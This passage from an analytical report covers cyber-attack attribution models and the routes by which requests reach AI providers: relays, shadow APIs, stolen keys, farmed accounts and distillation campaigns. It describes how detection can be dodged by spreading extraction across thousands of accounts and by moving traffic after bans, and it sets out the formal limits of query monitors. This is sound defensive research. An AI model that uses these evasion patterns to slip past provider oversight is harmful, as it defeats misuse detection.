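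Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why, after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. Syria probably knew who had done it, but it would have looked weak if it had accused Israel and then done nothing. In 2016, by contrast, public pressure made it increasingly hard for the US government to stay silent about the hacking of the Democratic National Committee, and it eventually blamed Russia. President Obama later said he doubted that shaming Russia would be effective.

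In this model, an invulnerable attacker always attacks, however good the victim's investigators are, but a vulnerable one may hold back. Suppose a vulnerable attacker would gain 2 from an attack and lose 8 if the victim blamed it, and the victim will stay silent unless it is knowledgeable. The attacker should go ahead only if it thinks the chance of a knowledgeable victim is below 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution, and does better to reduce what attackers gain or increase what they lose if blamed.

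The historical examples are weak support for the model. Nobody has measured how much silence harmed Syria, and if its silence is the evidence that silence did less harm than assigning blame, the model could fit whatever Syria did. Edwards and colleagues admit that the values are hard to estimate, and offer the model mainly as a guide to the questions a government should ask. The model also has only one possible attacker, so it doesn't cover cases where a victim has to choose between suspects.

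### Hiding behind other suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a victim with several potential attackers, at most one of which has an opportunity to attack at a time. The victim sees an imperfect clue and decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

The victim can make three kinds of mistake. It may fail to detect an attack, as Iran did when it blamed its broken centrifuges on faulty parts and incompetent engineers while Stuxnet was damaging them. It may blame the wrong party. In 1998 the United States first attributed intrusions into its military computers to Iraq, and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Or it may see an attack where there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt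 to get into its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to imitate such an attempt.

Retaliating against a guilty suspect is worth y to the victim, where y is between 0 and 1, and retaliating against an innocent one is worth y − 1. The victim therefore retaliates if it thinks the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. This is the earlier threshold with y as B and 1 − y as C. Here, the probability also depends on how often each suspect attacks, not only on the clue.

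Suppose a clue fits two states equally well. If they attack equally often, each has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty. If one starts attacking four times as often as the other, its chance of being guilty rises to 80 per cent and the quieter state's falls to 20 per cent. The quieter state is now less likely to face retaliation, so it has more reason to attack. Baliga and colleagues prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, every other attacker attacks at least as often as before. They also find that attackers are more likely to imitate an aggressive state, which may be why Russian hackers have posed as North Koreans and used Iranian tools.

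Better attribution can weaken deterrence in this model. An invented example shows how. Suppose a clue makes a suspect 80 per cent likely to be guilty, and the victim retaliates above 75 per cent. A guilty suspect always faces retaliation. Now the victim acquires a test that confirms guilt in half of the cases where the suspect is guilty and is otherwise inconclusive. If the result is inconclusive, the probability of guilt is:

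0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67

That is below 75 per cent, so the victim does nothing. The victim no longer punishes innocent suspects, but a guilty suspect now escapes punishment half the time and has more reason to attack. Some other improvements, such as reducing false alarms, strengthen deterrence.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky think a government should commit in advance to a retaliation policy, but not one that calls for more retaliation after every attack. When the evidence is especially ambiguous, it may do better to retaliate less. It should be toughest on the attackers it can most easily deter, who may not be the most aggressive ones. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they warn that a policy aimed only at China and Russia tempts other countries to attack. They also find that gaining a milder way to retaliate can undermine deterrence, presumably because the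 victim then uses it where attackers used to fear something worse. This is a reason to be cautious about mild steps, even if each one looks worthwhile by itself.

Baliga and colleagues' model assumes that a victim who knew the attacker's identity would always want to retaliate, while Edwards and colleagues' model focuses on victims who know it and would rather not retaliate. The second model seems more realistic for a small country attacked by a nuclear power.

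Neither model includes a sponsor working through a proxy, but the idea of hiding behind other suspects fits hacktivist fronts well. When dozens of independent groups attack after every air strike, a front that does the same attracts less suspicion.

### Does deniability still pay?

In *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022), Canfil argues that proxy conflict in cyberspace may no longer be worthwhile for sponsors. Cormac and Aldrich had similar doubts about deniability in covert action generally. These doubts are probably justified unless the proxy lowers the victim's confidence from above the threshold for accusing the sponsor to below it. If the victim accuses at 0.75, a proxy that lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.8 doesn't prevent the accusation. The sponsor has still given up some control and acquired partners who may talk, or who may claim an attack before it happens, as Cyber Army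 of Russia Reborn did.

Deniability can still keep a sponsor below the legal threshold for responsibility. Russia continues to use proxies, and Hakmeh and colleagues find no public evidence that years of disruption, indictments and sanctions have made it less reliant on them. This suggests that Moscow thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The finding is compatible with Canfil's argument, because Russia may value proxies mainly for their low cost, skills and publicity.

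### What happened to groups after exposure

Mandiant's 2013 report on APT1 is a well-known test of whether exposure works. The group paused for 41 days and later returned. A group may still be active during part of such a pause, since investigators can lose sight of it when it changes its tools and servers. *Named but Hardly Shamed*, a 2020 Columbia University study by Armelli and colleagues that Egloff and Smeets discuss, looked at disclosures about nine hacking groups. It found that the disclosures "unequivocally failed" if they were meant to deter similar behaviour, but the pauses that followed suggested that they had caused friction.

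Police operations have had mixed results. The July 2025 operation that took down NoName057(16)'s servers also led to seven arrest warrants. SOCRadar, a security company that monitors such groups, reports in *Hacktivism in 2025* that the group was inactive for only a few days and then attacked more often than before. More attacks do not necessarily mean more damage, since most attacks of this type do little harm. European authorities also warned volunteers that they could be prosecuted. The authorities thought that some of the less committed volunteers left, but nobody has verified how many.

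The operation against LockBit, one of the criminal gangs that Russia tolerates, did more lasting harm. LockBit supplied its ransomware to other criminals, known as affiliates. In February 2024 police seized its servers and exposed its internal data. The gang soon had a website again, but Hakmeh and colleagues report that affiliates stopped trusting the gang and that its activity fell sharply. LockBit may have suffered more than NoName057(16) because it depended on criminals who had to trust it with their money and identities. NoName057(16) allegedly had employees of a Russian state-founded organisation at its centre, and they had less to fear from foreign police.

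The effect of sanctions is harder to measure. In July 2025 Britain sanctioned 18 GRU officers and three units. Such officers often have few assets in Western countries, so the sanctions may do more to signal disapproval than to change behaviour. The European Union has its own cyber sanctions, but its member states must agree unanimously and have used them sparingly. Countries have expelled hundreds of Russian diplomats since 2022, mostly for espionage in general rather than for a particular cyber attack.

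Indictments can restrict where suspects travel. South Korea and Italy extradited Russians in connection with the Phobos ransomware, and another country extradited Victoria Dubranova to the United States. These cases may frighten people on the edges of a group more than officers who never leave Russia.

Hakmeh and colleagues conclude that these measures have produced tactical successes but have not degraded Russia's proxy system as a whole. New groups replace old ones, and the companies that rent them servers or move their money mostly stay in business. They recommend targeting those companies and coordinating sanctions with arrests and takedowns. This approach is plausible, and LockBit's decline gives it some support, but governments have rarely tried it on a large scale. Nobody can know how many attacks Russia's proxies would have carried out without these measures.

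### Exposure as a help to defenders

Even if exposure doesn't deter anyone, publishing technical details lets organisations look for past intrusions and block similar ones. The attackers may then have to rebuild an expensive secret tool, but they lose little if they relied on software that anyone can download.

A government could publish these details without naming a sponsor. In 2020 Anne Neuberger, who led the National Security Agency's cybersecurity work, explained why the agency had named the GRU when it warned about attacks on a particular software flaw. Network administrators have more flaws to fix than they have time or money for, she said, but they act quickly when they hear that a state intelligence service is using one. Her account of her own agency's work doesn't measure how many networks became safer. If she is right, defenders mainly need to know that some state is exploiting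 the flaw, so a government could give useful warnings before it is sure enough to accuse anyone.

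## Through whose hands does a request reach an AI model?

Investigators of state proxies usually start with an attack and look for the party behind it. An AI provider starts with a request and the account it came from, but several companies or people may have handled the request on the way. The route determines who could read the request, who knows the customer and whose name appears in the provider's records.

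### Six routes

The table shows the usual arrangement for each route. Farmed accounts are accounts that somebody opened in bulk, often to collect free trials or credits.

| Route | Who can read the request | Who knows the customer | Who pays | Whom the provider's records name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest wrapper | The wrapper's company and the provider | The wrapper's company | The wrapper's company | The wrapper's company |
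| Cloud platform | The platform, and the model's developer if their agreement allows it | The platform | The customer, through the platform | The customer in the platform's records, but perhaps only the platform in the developer's |
| Relay | The relay and the provider | The relay, sometimes only by a username or payment | The relay, from customers' fees or free credits | The supposed holder of the relay's account, who may not exist |
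| Shared or farmed account | The provider, and often anyone else who can log in | Whoever shared or sold the account | The account holder, or the provider if the use is free | The person who registered, or an invented one |
| Stolen key | The provider, and the thief if he resells access | The thief, if anyone | The victim | The victim |
| Silent forwarding by an AI company | The AI company, any relay it uses, and the provider | The AI company | The AI company | The supposed holders of the forwarding accounts |

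The company behind an honest wrapper can answer the provider's questions about its users, but other wrappers deceive their own users. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a China-based studio that built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who did not know their messages were going to Claude.

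Outsiders can also misuse a wrapper. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a project that turned the customer-support chatbot of Chipotle, an American restaurant chain, into a tool for writing software. If another company runs the model behind such a chatbot, its records will show the programmers' requests as coming from the restaurant chain.

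A relay's customers have to trust it with everything they write. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that encryption protects a request on its way to the relay and again on its way to the provider, but the relay decrypts it in between. The relay can read the request, keep a copy, add instructions or choose a different model. The provider sees only what the relay sends, so a harmful instruction could in principle have come from the relay instead of the customer.

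Some companies forward requests openly. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish documented channels, such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, from "shadow APIs". A documented channel discloses where it sends requests, and a registered company is responsible for it. A shadow API sells access on its own credentials, gets around the provider's regional restrictions and does not disclose where it sends requests. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 shadow APIs. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid company registration. A provider that traced a request to one of these services would usually find no company to question.

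When attackers use a stolen AI key, an investigator who traces their requests only as far as the account will suspect the key's owner, who is also a victim. Anthropic describes extortionists whom it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data for ransom. They stole an AI key during one break-in and used it for about three weeks while they attacked other organisations, including a French retail chain.

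These routes often combine. A relay may run on farmed accounts, stolen keys or both, and one account can carry many people's requests. Anthropic found that an account with a randomly generated email address was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In about an hour, one of them drafted an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. Nothing in the registration details indicated who that customer was.

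Rival organisations may use the same relay network. Anthropic attributes one large set of fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba, but found that some of them also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. As with FireEye's "digital quartermasters", investigators can tell from the shared accounts that the customers have a common supplier, but not which customer sent a given request.

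### The market for cheap access

People buy from relays to save money and to get access that a provider refuses them. American companies do not allow people in China to use Claude or ChatGPT, but *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants spend their days selling access to both. These resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. Because a payment can identify the customer, a reseller may know far more than the provider does about who sent a request.

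Okta, which sells login software, investigated the market in mid-2026 and found discounts of 70 to 90 per cent on subscriptions. One service, Poison Claude, charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price per token, the short piece of text that providers use as a billing unit. According to its website, it pooled accounts that had free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud platform gave new customers.

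At those rates, $100 of credit brings in only $5 to $15 from customers who pay by the token, so the business can make money only if its operators get each account for less than that. This fits Okta's view that the operators probably registered accounts fraudulently. It also means Amazon pays for most of what the customers use.

A configuration mistake revealed that Poison Claude had 881 users, 872 of them active. Ecomagent, a similar service that said it relied on credits meant for startups, had fewer than 1,000. Both are small, but Okta thinks the Chinese-language services are more numerous and much larger. Nobody seems to have measured the whole market.

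Other resellers use stolen access. Running large language models on somebody else's account is called "LLMjacking". *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group published with Mandiant in November, reports that victims have faced fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and that victims included banks, shops, and technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, gives the highest cost, up to $1 million. These figures come from cases serious enough for the victims to call in investigators, so typical losses are probably smaller.

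The same research describes "LLM mixers". *The LLMJacked cloud bill is affecting SA organisations* (Juma, 2026) explains that these underground services pool stolen cloud credentials and keys and resell access to models. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in eight hours"; Antipov, 2026) reports that hackers sold unlimited access for $60 and left a victim with a bill of almost $1 million. Half a million requests in eight hours is about 17 a second, far more than any one person could type. The $60 price makes sense only because someone else pays the bill, since a seller would need to sell nearly 17,000 such packages to cover $1 million.

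Some sellers also cheat their customers. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, it calls GTG-50021, that offered cheap access to Claude. The group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their Anthropic login details and passed them to other resellers. The provider could therefore trace a stranger's request to the account of someone who only wanted a discount.

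Relays can also sell their customers' conversations, which AI companies can use for distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought conversations that intermediaries had recorded between their users and Claude. In such a case, the intermediary may hold the best evidence about who sent a request, and may have sold it to a company with no interest in investigating misuse.

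According to Anthropic, another Chinese company, MiniMax, set up its own relay through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The relay offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect conversations for training. If so, the relay resembled a hacktivist front. But a reseller that only wanted to make money might also focus on American models that its customers could not easily get elsewhere. Anthropic does not explain in its report how it linked the shell company to MiniMax, so outsiders cannot check the most important part of the claim.

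### Free access as raw material

Hou and colleagues studied software that turns the free access AI companies offer through their websites and apps into an API for other programs, a practice they call "freeloading". They searched the code-hosting site GitHub and used an AI model to help trace what happened to requests in more than 1,200 candidate projects. After checking the results by hand, they were left with 513 projects that drew on 64 services. They could read the terms of 62 of these services, and 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access, account sharing or redistribution.

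The researchers found that 93 per cent of the projects dated from 2026. New projects rose from 41 in July to 91 in September. These figures suggest rapid growth but may exaggerate it, because a search in late 2026 misses older projects that their owners had already deleted.

The number of projects is also a poor guide to how many people use them. The median project had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, while the ten most popular had 89 per cent of all the stars. Of 199 projects that the researchers could follow for three months after the month of their creation, 110 received no further code changes. A few popular tools probably account for most of the use. Some people may run such a tool only for themselves. The account holder and the operator are then the same person, and the provider's records may be accurate.

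### Which model answers?

A relay can save money by substituting a cheaper model for the one a customer requested, and the customer cannot see which model answered. This matters for tracing because a request for Claude that goes to another company's model leaves no record at Anthropic. Several research groups have tried to find out how often relays substitute models.

Zhang and colleagues started with papers from two AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that used language models through an API, and 21 of these used a shadow API. They searched for other code that used the same services and found 17 services that appeared in 187 academic papers. They then tested eight models at each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses at which a service offers a model). Their main method was fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to set questions with those of known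 models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one on sale. At two of the services, the model sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4, a small Chinese model.

In four of the eleven mismatches, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same company, which a dishonest relay would have little reason to supply. The largest fall in accuracy came from endpoints that passed the identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37 per cent through each of the three services. The fingerprints still matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the services may have changed something else, such as the model's settings.

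*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model often answers such a question the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong, while other models answer differently. The test counts how often a relay's answers differ from the genuine model's, and flags the relay if they differ more often than chance would explain, given how often the genuine model's own answers vary.

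The researchers had 681 questions for Claude Opus 4.6. When asked a second time, the genuine model gave a different answer to 4.3 per cent of them, or about 29. On one platform the rate was 19.7 per cent, or about 134 questions if every question received a usable answer.

Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of the 28 endpoints they examined on six relay platforms. Six of the seven were supposed to be Claude models, though two of those results were close to the threshold. Price seemed to matter, because among seven platforms that sold Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, the test flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on only one. A flag doesn't show why the answers differ, and the researchers say finding the cause would require independent evidence.

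When Fang and colleagues tried the fingerprinting tool from Zhang and colleagues' earlier study, it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine endpoints. Zhang and colleagues had found a false alarm rate of only 3 per cent. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but if their higher rate is closer to the truth, several of the eleven mismatches could be false alarms.

In November 2026 Wu and colleagues published a broader study of 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the genuine model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. They asked each question five times and compared the answers with those from the official API. They found differences at 7 of the 10 relays that charged less than the official price, and at 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large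 would appear about 7 per cent of the time, so the evidence linking lower prices to different answers is only suggestive.

The results were not very stable. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, seven gained or lost a flag. The test could also miss a partial substitution. It detected only 4 per cent of cases in simulations where GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, gave a quarter of the answers. The sample left out relays that lacked an English interface or did not accept credit cards or PayPal, so it reveals little about sellers like those in Beijing.

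Wu and colleagues also checked whether relays altered anything besides the choice of model. They found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to harmless requests. However, four relays returned instructions to use software tools even though the researchers had disabled those tools. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The researchers could not tell whether these relays had inflated the count or added hidden text, in which case the provider received words that the customer never wrote.

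### Users who were sent to Claude without knowing it

People who think they are using a Chinese model may also be using an American one. In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and DeepSeek had silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own.

Anthropic says that in one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests, most of them to Opus, one of Claude's larger versions. The requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek allegedly selected some customers who used its models through other companies' coding tools and sent their requests to Opus. Both companies also saved conversations to train their own models.

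Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. These figures cover the companies' whole distillation campaigns, so they do not measure how many customer requests were forwarded.

Some of the customers apparently worked for states. One, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army, gave surveillance footage of a single person to what seemed to be Kimi and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Engineers working on a system for a Chinese city's police used DeepSeek to build a tool that compared people's movements with police records. Another DeepSeek user was handling data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry, and the forwarded requests exposed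 working login details for a Russian government database.

Businesses were affected too. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and login details from several major companies through Kimi. An employee of a Chinese technology company gave DeepSeek the full specifications and strategic aims of an important AI programme. Both sets of material reached an American company.

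Anthropic received these requests, so it is well placed to describe what they contained and which accounts sent them. It is less clear how Anthropic established that they came from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers, because its report describes that conclusion in more detail than the evidence. Anthropic also acknowledges that it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding. It competes with Moonshot and DeepSeek, and its account of the two cases includes no response from either. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* later reported, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. An investigation suggests that the regulator took the allegations seriously, but it does not confirm them.

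If the allegations are true, the user with the surveillance footage asked Kimi a question and did not ask Moonshot to involve Claude, so the user was not a sponsor. Whoever opened the fraudulent accounts deceived Anthropic, and the user had no reason to know the accounts existed. If Moonshot did not disclose the forwarding, it deceived the user as well.

The user is still responsible for the purpose of the request, which was to watch somebody. Moonshot is responsible for sending the request to Claude and for exposing its customer's data. Saying that the Chinese army "used Claude" would confuse these two responsibilities, because it implies that someone in the army chose an American model and found a way around Anthropic's restrictions. Turla's use of Iranian hackers' servers created a similar risk for investigators.

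Anthropic alleges that Xiaomi saved customers' conversations with Xiaomi's own models and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi gave Claude's answers to those customers. On this account, Xiaomi was the end user of the requests, although other people had written much of the text. An investigator who found a customer's name in a request could wrongly conclude that the customer had asked Claude for help.

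The Beijing resellers' customers ask for Claude or ChatGPT by name and may know that the provider does not allow its use in China, but many probably have ordinary reasons for wanting access. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A provider that discovers a relay has good evidence that somebody is breaking its access rules, but only weak evidence that any particular customer means harm.

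## How does an AI provider trace requests sent through others?

A provider that has found a relay still has to work out who sent a particular request, and its account records rarely name that person. Anthropic's investigators get leads from detection tools, the enforcement team, partners and public sources, according to *Threat Intelligence*, the company's short description of their work. They then study the activity and try to identify who is behind it "where the evidence allows".

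### What a provider holds

Much of a provider's evidence belongs to the technical layer of Rid and Buchanan's Q Model. Some concerns how an attacker organised the work (the operational layer), and a little concerns who is responsible (the strategic layer).

| Evidence | What it can help establish | Layer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment records | Who registered, and which accounts share a payment method | Technical | The name may belong to a victim of theft, or to nobody |
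| Network metadata, such as internet addresses | Which machines and software sent the requests | Technical | The last machine may be a relay's |
| Timing | Whether one program runs several accounts | Technical | Honest companies also do this |
| Text of requests | What the operator is doing, and sometimes for whom | Operational, sometimes strategic | Operators lie, and relays mix customers together |
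| Shared tools and files | Which accounts belong to one operation | Operational | People copy and sell tools |
| Partners' reports | What happened elsewhere, and who the people are | Any | Partners may depend on the same evidence |

In the hypothetical case of the dental-supply firm, the account records lead to the firm. Metadata might show that requests have started to arrive from an unfamiliar machine, but it would look the same if an employee were on a business trip. The text of the requests is more revealing, because a dental supplier has no obvious reason to ask for help breaking into a hospital's network. Together, this evidence suggests that someone stole the firm's key, but it doesn't identify the thief or the relay's customer.

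The text may also be available only for a limited time. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen access to AI models, says that the company's Azure OpenAI service stores requests and answers for up to 30 days. The service stores none for approved customers who have turned off abuse monitoring.

Sometimes the text of a request looks innocent. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies so they could earn money for their government. About 61 per cent of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, and 26 per cent was general programming. Many honest programmers ask for the same help. Anthropic discovered these accounts through public reporting and found more by exchanging information with partners.

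Partners can also help identify the people involved. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, tipped off Anthropic about an operator in the Central African Republic whose articles looked like a local journalist's. Anthropic says the project's reporting also independently confirmed the identities of those involved. Because the same project supplied the tip, this confirmation is weaker than if two separate investigations had identified the same people.

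### Reading the operator's instructions

CrowdStrike admitted in the Putter Panda case that it had no "smoking keyboards". An AI provider can come closer to such direct evidence, because operators tell the model what they want. In 2025 an extortionist who may have affected at least 17 organisations gave Claude a file of standing instructions, which included preferred methods and a cover story about testing companies' security under contract. Investigators of ordinary break-ins rarely see such a document unless they seize the attacker's computer.

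Operators often reveal more than they intend. People running three Iranian influence campaigns hid their location when they registered, but Anthropic found that they repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation. The institutions' branding also appeared in the footers of the operators' documents. Rid and Buchanan thought that attackers' mistakes made the most convincing evidence, and attackers can now also make them when they use AI models.

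Operators also lie to the model, as the extortionist did about the security contracts. Someone who wanted to frame a ministry could claim to work there. A long record of consistent working files would be harder to fake than a single remark, though a patient attacker might manage it. Even honest operators can be wrong about how well they did. One company's software recorded millions of views and likes for a Malaysian official's social media account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures.

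Shared files help to link accounts. Anthropic found influence operators reusing the same written instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. The operators did not need to know each other, so the files reveal a common organiser or supplier but do not show that any of them ever met.

A provider also cannot see what happens to work after it leaves its platform. Anthropic may see an influence campaign while its operators are still planning it, before a social network has any posts to examine. But Anthropic's view of the campaign "ends once it's live", and after that it relies on public sources and other companies. It may be able to watch a break-in for longer, because an AI agent that runs commands on a victim's network usually sends the results back to the model. Operators divide their work among several companies' models, as the studio behind the fake dating apps did, so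 one provider may see only part of an operation.

### One customer behind many accounts

A provider that only counts each account's requests can miss an enormous operation. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds, which is more than a person would type but which a small company's software could easily send. Anthropic had to link the accounts to see that this was the largest distillation campaign it had measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

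Other campaigns were even less conspicuous. Xiaomi sent 400,000 requests through about 1,500 accounts over 20 days, an average of about 13 a day per account. The customer requests that Moonshot forwarded averaged fewer than six a day per account. These averages may hide large differences between accounts, and the accounts may also have carried other traffic.

The rate of use is a poor clue to whether an account is being used for distillation. A simulation in *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) assumes that a distillation account makes about 132 requests a day (four sessions of 33) and an honest heavy user about 125 (five sessions of 25). The simulated accounts differ much more in how they reach the model, since 95 per cent of the distillers use the API and only 25 per cent of the heavy users do. However, honest software companies also use the API.

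According to Anthropic, the campaign's software added the same instruction to each request from Alibaba's accounts, telling Claude to write out its reasoning. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the requests quickly moved to another group. Anthropic says it now tries to attribute such activity to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time.

One person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake political news with a program that always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which is at least 100 batches, or an average of only three or four per account. The unusual format links the accounts but doesn't show who benefited, and Anthropic found no proof that the political party the stories favoured had directed or paid for them.

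### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese AI companies, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account over the whole period.

| Company | Exchanges | Main evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised requests, shared payment methods, and metadata that led to particular researchers |
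| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Shared payments and synchronised requests link accounts to each other but don't identify the company behind them. To identify the companies, Anthropic relied mainly on metadata, and in some cases on partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions. But it did not publish the metadata or explain what they contained, so outsiders can't judge how easily somebody could have forged them.

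The timing evidence against MiniMax is weaker, partly because anyone could read the company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, but many honest customers also switch to the latest model.

The disclosure does not seem to have stopped the campaigns. The totals Anthropic reported in September 2026 were about 80 times as high as before for DeepSeek and almost seven times as high for Moonshot, though some of the increase may reflect better detection.

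### Many customers behind one account

A relay creates the opposite problem, because its accounts carry requests from unrelated people. In February Anthropic described a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with other customers' requests. If investigators treat such an account as one person, they may wrongly attribute a virologist's questions, a student's essay and a programmer's errors to a single suspect.

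A provider that links 20,000 accounts because they run on the same machines has found the relay, but it has also put all the relay's customers in one group. If one customer asks for help with a crime, the others may look like accomplices. To find the person responsible, investigators then have to separate the requests by language, subject or shared files. They may fail if a customer sends only one short question.

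### How well can researchers link accounts?

Providers publish little about how they link accounts, but an independent researcher has tested two approaches. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines what providers can learn from the text alone. Khilar took a large public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models and added groups of 50 accounts that sent distillation requests.

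Monitors that examined each account separately caught almost none of these campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests caught the simplest campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. In earlier tests, at least 94 per cent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12 to 31 per cent of the campaign's accounts, so investigators would still have had to find the rest.

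Honest customers can look just like distillers. When Khilar simulated a team testing a model with a standard set of maths problems from three or ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80 per cent of weeks. Khilar proves that no monitor can avoid this problem if the two groups' requests are truly alike. Suppose such an honest group appears in a share π of weeks. The monitor can't distinguish it from a campaign, so it flags both with the same probability, β. False alarms then occur in at least πβ of weeks. If the provider accepts false alarms in no more than a share α of weeks:

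β ≤ α ÷ π

With α at 0.01 and π at 0.1, the monitor can detect at most one campaign in ten. Relays are especially hard to detect because their requests come from real users.

The inserted accounts also made up 14 to 50 per cent of each test group, far more than a provider with many thousands of customers would face. At shares of 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable. These results are a reason not to rely on text alone, and Khilar recommends combining it with metadata.

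The other approach ignores the text and uses the times at which requests arrive and answers finish. In Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, the idea is that accounts run by the same software often take turns. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, so that exactly eight accounts are busy at any moment. If 40 unrelated people were each busy a fifth of the time, eight would also be busy on average, but the number would vary. Its variance would be:

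40 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 6.4

Khilar divides the variance of the total by the sum of the accounts' variances. This ratio is about 1 for unrelated accounts and 0 for the idealised program, because the program's total never changes.

Timing works best when investigators already know some of the accounts. Starting with a fifth of a campaign's accounts, Khilar ranked other accounts by how likely they were to belong to it. For several types of campaign, the probability that a campaign account ranked above an unrelated one was between 0.92 and 1. Even at 0.92, many innocent people would rank near the top, because an average of 240 out of 3,000 unrelated accounts would rank above a given campaign account.

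The method also found two groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that Khilar considers real relays. But it missed campaigns that Khilar had inserted into real traffic when it searched without any known accounts. Khilar writes that timing shows that accounts "share machinery, not why". A legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts, for example, produces the same patterns as a campaign.

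### Mistaken links and lost privacy

A customer can lose their account because of a mistaken link. Anthropic sometimes asks users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail. An innocent person may therefore have to provide an identity document because their requests resembled someone else's.

Khilar cites figures from Anthropic, whose classifiers ban tens of thousands of distillation accounts with a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. The number of wrongful bans this implies depends on how Anthropic calculated the rate. If it is the share of bans that are mistaken, 50,000 bans would include fewer than 50 mistakes. If it is the share of honest accounts that are banned, a provider with 10 million honest accounts could wrongly ban almost 10,000 of them.

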